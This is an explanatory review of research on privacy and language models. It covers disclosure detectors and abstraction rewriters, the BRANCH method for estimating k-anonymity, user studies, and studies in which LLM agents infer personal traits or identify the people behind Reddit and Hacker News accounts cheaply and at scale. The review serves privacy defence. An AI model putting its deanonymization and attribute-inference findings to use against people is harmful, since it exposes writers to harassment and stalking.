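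Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, combine attack testing with something close to importance rating. Their system infers the writer's purpose, limits how much the text may reveal about each trait, and removes clues that don't serve that purpose. On the Reddit data, it cut a model's guessing accuracy from 65.0% to 35.3%, slightly better than the 36.5% for Staab and colleagues' method. A paraphrasing model cut accuracy only to 61.4%, which supports the decision not to rely on paraphrase. But on a set of synthetic comments, Staab and colleagues' method hid more, with accuracy at 33.4% against 41.0%. This suggests that keeping the details a writer wants to share can leave an attacker more clues. Shen and colleagues' system kept more of the original text on both datasets, though their utility score partly rewards changing fewer words.

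A tool that rewords only what it recognizes as personal can do much worse. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) built *Rescriber*, a browser extension that finds personal details in chatbot prompts and offers to replace them with placeholders or abstractions. They took the abstraction option from Dou and colleagues. When Wang and colleagues ran Rescriber on comments that each implied one trait, its abstractions blocked the inference in 12% of the comments where it found anything to change, and its placeholders in 24%. ChatGPT blocked 50%, but unlike Rescriber, it was told which trait to hide. In one comment, Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", and the attacking model still inferred that the writer was married, since people with families often are.

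An abstraction has to obscure the details that reveal the private information. In another comment, about a ghost in the Munich Residenz, ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the attacker still named Munich. A participant succeeded by writing "the local ghost story spot", changing the monarch to a man and dropping "ornate". Among 124 rewrites by participants that Wang and colleagues examined closely, 67% of those using abstraction worked, compared with 37% of those using paraphrase. The researchers had picked roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so the ranking of the two methods is more informative than the percentages.

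Attackers can also try to recover the original words from a rewrite. *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* (2026) tests this attack by giving a model a list of candidates for the hidden span, and the results suggest that rewrites are easier to reverse when they preserve more of the meaning. A rewrite such as "a state bordering Mexico" leaves only four US states as candidates.

Models can infer personal attributes even after disclosures are deleted. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed every message that a model had flagged as stating an attribute such as age, gender or religion. A Llama model then inferred attributes from the remaining messages, with F1 scores of 0.76 for gender, 0.86 for country and 0.51 for age bracket, on a scale from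 0 to 1. The country score is the least surprising, since most Brazilians can be identified by their use of Portuguese.

The model relied heavily on stereotypes, such as treating technical questions as a sign that the user was a man. It misidentified almost half of the women as men and didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella point out that such errors also cause harm. A chat history also contains far more text than a Reddit post. But the study still shows a limit of any span-based tool, because topic and style remain after the disclosures are gone.

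### Detection and rewriting in users' hands

Dou and colleagues tested their detector and rewriter separately and left a user study of the two together to future work. In the closest trial, Zhou and colleagues had 12 ChatGPT users who already had privacy concerns try a tool called Rescriber. Each user tried it on one of their own prompts and one the researchers supplied, with two different language models behind the tool. Users still found the answer to the edited prompt satisfactory in 84% of all attempts, and in 25 of 32 attempts (78%) with their own prompts.

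Participants used placeholders more often than abstractions, averaging 1.0 and 0.3 respectively in satisfactory attempts with their own prompts. A chatbot can answer a message about "[NAME1]", and Rescriber puts the real name back when it displays the reply. Reddit users would probably prefer abstractions, because people reading their posts would see only the placeholder.

The comments on abstraction are more relevant to the team's rewriter. One participant was happy to change "Yonkers, NY" to "a city in NY", because ChatGPT could still recommend places in the region. Another rejected "State Park" as a replacement for "downtown Troy" because it changed the meaning. A third lost confidence when the tool replaced a city's name with "major city in Midwest" once and "my city" another time. Offering three choices, as Dou and colleagues do, might make such variation look intentional, but the user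 would still have to judge which choice is vague enough.

The trial gives some reason to doubt that users can judge how well a rewriting tool protects them. On a separate benchmark, Rescriber found 88% of the personal details when it ran on GPT-4o and 63% when it ran on a small Llama model, yet the trial's participants rated the two versions about equally for reducing disclosure and easing their concerns. The trial had only twelve participants, too few to rule out a real difference in opinion. Still, users' satisfaction is weak evidence that a tool protects them, so a trial on Reddit would need to test the edited posts against an attacker as well as ask users what they thought.

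## Language models as privacy tools: risk estimates and re-identification since 2025

Before 2024, most research on language models and privacy treated the models as the danger. Models can memorize and repeat passages of their training data, including people's personal details, and infer traits that a writer never stated. Researchers mostly responded by changing the models. They limited how much any one person's data could influence training, blocked the output of memorized passages, or told models in the prompt to protect personal information. Ritter, Xu and Das tried the prompting approach in a 2023 paper with Yang Chen and Ethan Mendes.

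Dou and colleagues instead gave a language model to the person writing the post. They argue that leaks begin with what people publish, so a tool that helps someone remove a detail or make it vaguer before posting addresses a root cause. A detail that never goes online also can't end up in a later model's training data. The same is true of details left out of chatbot conversations, which companies may store and train on. Keeping details out of training data is a modest benefit, because the tool affects only new text from people who use it.

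Running a model on the writer's own device keeps the draft private and, as Dou and colleagues point out, costs less than prompting a company's model. The detector is already small enough to run there. The rewriter has 7 billion parameters, which take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, would shrink them to 3.5 gigabytes at four bits and let the rewriter run on many personal devices, but the team left measuring its effect on quality to future work.

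### When a failure reassures

The ethics statement's claim that failures "tend towards overprotection" is only partly true of the detector. DeBERTa's scores for family disclosures imply that it marked 58 spans in the test sentences, 25 of which matched the 44 that annotators had marked. It flagged too much, which fits the claim, but it also failed to match 19 real disclosures. For mental health, it matched 30 of 46. The detector may have highlighted some of the unmatched disclosures with the wrong boundaries, which would still have alerted the writer.

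If the detector misses a disclosure, the post can look safer than it is, and a reassured writer may share more. Krsek and colleagues cite evidence that detailed privacy settings can lead people to disclose more, because they assume that more control means less risk.

### How BRANCH estimates a k-value

Interviewees had asked why a highlighted detail was risky, and Xu had suggested something like a password strength bar. In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, Zheng, Das, Ritter and Xu (2025) tried to calculate a number that such a bar could show. They adapted k-anonymity, a standard for databases. A table meets it if every record looks the same as at least k − 1 others on traits such as age and gender. The owner of a table can count the matching records, but a Reddit user has no table of everyone who might have written a post, so their method, BRANCH, uses a language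 model's knowledge of population statistics to estimate how many people match.

The model first selects the disclosures for which a statistic could plausibly exist. It then orders them, generally from broad to specific, to make the shares it needs easier to estimate. For example, the share of tech workers who are women is easier to find than the share of women who work in tech.

Next, the model identifies which earlier traits affect each new one. Among tech workers in a certain town, for example, owning a home has little to do with gender, so the model leaves housing out of the gender estimate. The result is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which traits depend on which. BRANCH turns each trait into a question, such as what percentage of the town's tech workers are mothers. It splits some questions into parts and simplifies those the model can't answer confidently. Finally, a program multiplies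 the estimated shares by the population.

Here is an invented example. A woman on maternity leave from a tech job names her town, which has 50,000 residents. Suppose 10% of them work in tech, 40% of those workers are women, and 3% of those women are on maternity leave. Then

k = 50,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.03 = 60.

If she names only her state, which has 5 million residents, k rises to 6,000 if the same shares hold statewide, but they may not. If only 5% of the state's residents work in tech, k is 3,000. If she keeps the town and leaves out the maternity leave, k is 2,000. Highlighting each phrase would not show her that, in this example, blurring the location protects her more than hiding the leave. Blurring the location also keeps the detail she probably wants advice about.

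Ignoring a dependency can badly distort the result. One of the paper's examples mentions both autism and social anxiety. OpenAI's o3-mini, reasoning step by step without BRANCH, used a rate of 10% for social anxiety among people in general. Zheng and colleagues estimate the rate among autistic people at 50%, so this error alone made o3-mini's k five times too small.

### How good the estimates are

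Zheng and colleagues collected 220 documents: 130 real Reddit posts, 50 synthetic ones and 40 conversations with ChatGPT. Annotators found the disclosures, built a network by hand, looked up the statistics and calculated k. They did this at least twice for each document because there is often more than one reasonable way to order the traits, which gave 230 reference values for the 106 test documents.

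The reference values are also estimates. To check their method, the annotators applied it to 100 groups whose size was known from official records, without looking at those records. Their estimates were off by 22% on average, much less than the factor of five that the main test allows. The table gives the percentage of model estimates within a factor of five of the reference value.

| Model | Without BRANCH | With BRANCH |
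|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 59.13 | 72.61 |
| GPT-4o | 55.22 | 66.96 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 46.09 | 51.74 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 43.04 | 56.52 |

Without BRANCH, the first three models reasoned step by step, while the small Llama answered directly. BRANCH helped most with complicated posts. On posts with four or more disclosures, o3-mini's estimates were within range 74% of the time with BRANCH and 55% without it. But the best results came from models that run on a company's servers. The fine-tuned Llama, the only model in the table that would fit comfortably on an ordinary laptop, did slightly worse with BRANCH than o3-mini did without it.

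With BRANCH, the two OpenAI models gave a k more than five times too high in 12.17% of cases, seriously underestimating the risk. These cases make up about two in five of the estimates outside the range, so the errors lean only slightly toward overprotection. The paper's impact statement repeats that failures add no risk, but acknowledges that some documents will look safer than they are.

Repeating the estimate can reveal some of the errors. Zheng and colleagues ran BRANCH with GPT-4o five times on each Reddit test post and averaged the answers. The average was within range for 86% of posts where the five answers were fairly consistent and 49% where they varied widely. A tool could use this variation to flag estimates that are likely to be unreliable, but it would need several times as much computation.

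All the models received the correct list of disclosures, so the test did not measure how well BRANCH would perform if a real detector supplied them. Detection errors would often make k too large and so understate the risk, because missing a disclosure can only enlarge the group or leave it unchanged. If a detector missed the maternity leave in the invented example, the woman would see an estimate of 2,000 instead of 60.

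Zheng and colleagues assume a reader, such as a close friend, who knows the relevant circumstances and knows someone who fits them. A k-value of 1 therefore doesn't mean that any stranger could name the writer, because no public database lists who had a miserable birthday party or argued with a landlord last week. Even with a k-value of 60, a boss could identify the writer of a post that mentions being on leave if only one employee is on leave. The team hopes to produce separate estimates for different readers, such as coworkers and strangers.

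Li and colleagues at Columbia University added a simplified version of BRANCH and their own disclosure extractor to a system that rewrites chatbot queries before sending them to a remote model. Answers improved for five of the six local models they tried, but four leaked more direct identifiers than before. The k-values had not been checked against real statistics.

### Putting the number in front of people

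For their 2026 survey, Krsek and colleagues asked 44 Reddit users in the United States to each finish three comic strips about population risk estimates. In one strip, Emma wants advice about an ex-partner who is harassing her online, but fears he will recognize her post. She tries a tool that estimates how many people the draft could describe. Participants wrote what happens next in the blank last panel. Across the study, the strips showed the estimate in five ways: as a plain number, on a meter, as a rating of low, moderate or high risk, by type of reader, or broken down by disclosure.

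In 98 of the 132 stories, the estimate changed how the character saw the risk, and in 87 the character made moderate edits. The character escaped re-identification in 79 stories, 18 of them because the character never posted. In the other 61, fewer than half of the total, the character posted and stayed unidentified. Eleven characters were re-identified, and in most of the remaining stories the outcome was unclear.

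The warnings also had drawbacks. Among the 98 stories in which the warnings changed the character's view of the risk, 63 described anxiety or other distress. In 25 of the 132 stories, the character decided not to post, deleted posts or left Reddit. Someone in Emma's position would lose a source of help by doing so. One participant imagined a character who made her post generic enough to be safe and received equally generic advice.

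Some participants misunderstood k, the number of people who fit a description. One read a k of 20 as a 1-in-20 chance of being identified and thought the character would be relieved. Those odds apply to someone picking at random from the 20 matching people, but not to an ex-partner, who wouldn't pick at random. Another participant took a k of 100 for the highest possible risk score.

No design was a clear favorite. Krsek and colleagues recommend that any such tool explain how someone could exploit a disclosure and how it calculated the estimate, suggest wording that lowers the risk but keeps the message, and use plain language. The team's existing abstraction model could suggest the wording, and BRANCH's list of shares could show where the estimate came from. Explaining what a particular reader could do with the details would take more work.

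Participants in this study imagined the behavior without using a working tool or risking anything of their own, and they could decide whether Emma's ex-partner found the post. The 79 escapes therefore show that people find the idea believable, but not how often it would work. The problems participants foresaw are more useful to a designer. In 16 stories, for instance, they doubted that the estimate covered everything that could identify the character, including what someone might learn from the character's other posts.

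### Identifying whole accounts

In February 2026, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues reported in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that AI agents could often identify the person behind an account from its posting history. They tested an agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. After the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, the agent correctly identified 226 users, or 67%. It named the wrong person for 25 and mostly declined to answer for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

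These users were easier to identify than most because they had linked their accounts to their real names, so they had little reason to be careful about what else they revealed. For ethical reasons, Lermen and colleagues didn't try to identify Hacker News or Reddit users who were hiding their identities. In two smaller sets of Reddit users, academics and people discussing their careers, the agents identified between 25% and 52% of users, and 72% to 90% of the agents' answers were correct.

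The closest thing to a test on people who expected anonymity used redacted interviews, published by Anthropic, in which scientists described how they use AI. The agent appears to have identified 9 of the 33 scientists who talked about their past research, and it named two others who didn't fit. Lermen and colleagues had to judge the matches by hand and couldn't fully confirm them. Scientists are also unusually easy to find because they publish under their own names.

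The 67% is therefore not an estimate of the risk to a typical Reddit user, but the low cost of each attempt is still a concern. An investigator might have spent hours on each account, which protected people whom nobody considered worth that effort. At $4 each, a thousand attempts cost $4,000, and stronger models have been released since the experiment.

### Why advice on one post falls short

A risk estimate for a single draft leaves out everything the account has already published. Suppose a user's profile shows that they live in a state of 5 million people, and five of their posts each mention a different trait shared by one resident in 20. Each post alone has a k of 250,000 people. But if the traits are unrelated, someone who reads all five posts can expect only one or two people to match, since 5,000,000 ÷ 20⁵ is about 1.6. A tool that checks each post separately could therefore approve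 all five, even though together they make the user identifiable.

Older posts can also undo an abstraction. Changing an exact age to "early 30s" achieves little if the same account gave the exact age a week earlier. The writer edits each post only once, when posting it, but an attacker can return to the archive years later with a better model.

In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues found direct evidence that people become easier to re-identify as they share more details. They split the film discussions of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles per user and tested whether a model could match them. The attack did not need users to mention a job, town or age. When it was set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it found 3.1% of the users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

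Writing style also becomes more identifying as comments accumulate. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, cite an experiment in which a program tried to recognize Reddit authors. The right author was among its top eight candidates 2% of the time when it saw one comment and 93% of the time when it saw 16. Span abstraction keeps the author's other words, so it also preserves the style that such a program uses.

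Ma and colleagues generate several complete rewrites of each post, then choose among them by considering the whole account, to make the posts together harder to trace to one person. They tested this on 250 bloggers by having a program match 16 rewritten posts to another 16 by the same person. The right blogger was among the program's top eight candidates 61.4% of the time, compared with 83.6% and 94.0% for two methods that rewrite each post separately. The program also succeeded more often when they chose from the same rewrites without considering the whole account. Planning across posts helps, but 61.4% is still a high rate, and the rewritten posts keep their original topics and events. The method also replaces every sentence, which few people who go to a support forum will want.

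### What partial protection can do

Many of the readers people fear will never use an AI agent to analyze an entire account. A brother-in-law who comes across one post, or a scammer looking for something to mention in an email, uses only what he happens to read. Making the right detail less specific may be enough to stop either of them.

Abstraction could also help against automated attacks. The film experiment suggests that people who reveal less are harder to match, although those who discussed ten films in both places had probably written more overall, which may also have made them easier to match. Lermen and colleagues' agents declined to answer when their confidence was low, so a vaguer history might turn some correct identifications into abstentions. Nobody appears to have tested this with the team's rewriter, but it would be fairly simple to run the same attack on accounts before and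 after abstraction and compare the results.

Single-post advice makes the most sense for a throwaway account, which someone opens to ask one sensitive question and then abandons. If the account has no other posts, BRANCH's estimate leaves out much less. The writer would still have to avoid details and habits of phrasing that connect the post to their main account.

Websites can make bulk collection harder by limiting how fast outsiders can download posts and by detecting automated scraping. Lermen and colleagues suggest both measures. They also suggest monitoring by AI companies, but doubt that these companies can reliably block the attacks, because the individual requests look much like ordinary use.

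For people with long-standing accounts, the obvious improvement is a tool that checks each draft against all their earlier posts. Zheng and colleagues leave this to future work, and their documents contain at most about ten disclosures each, far fewer than years of posts might contain. Such a tool would have to assemble the profile that an attacker wants, which is a strong reason to keep it on the user's own computer. For now, it would have to rely there on the smaller models that estimate k least accurately.
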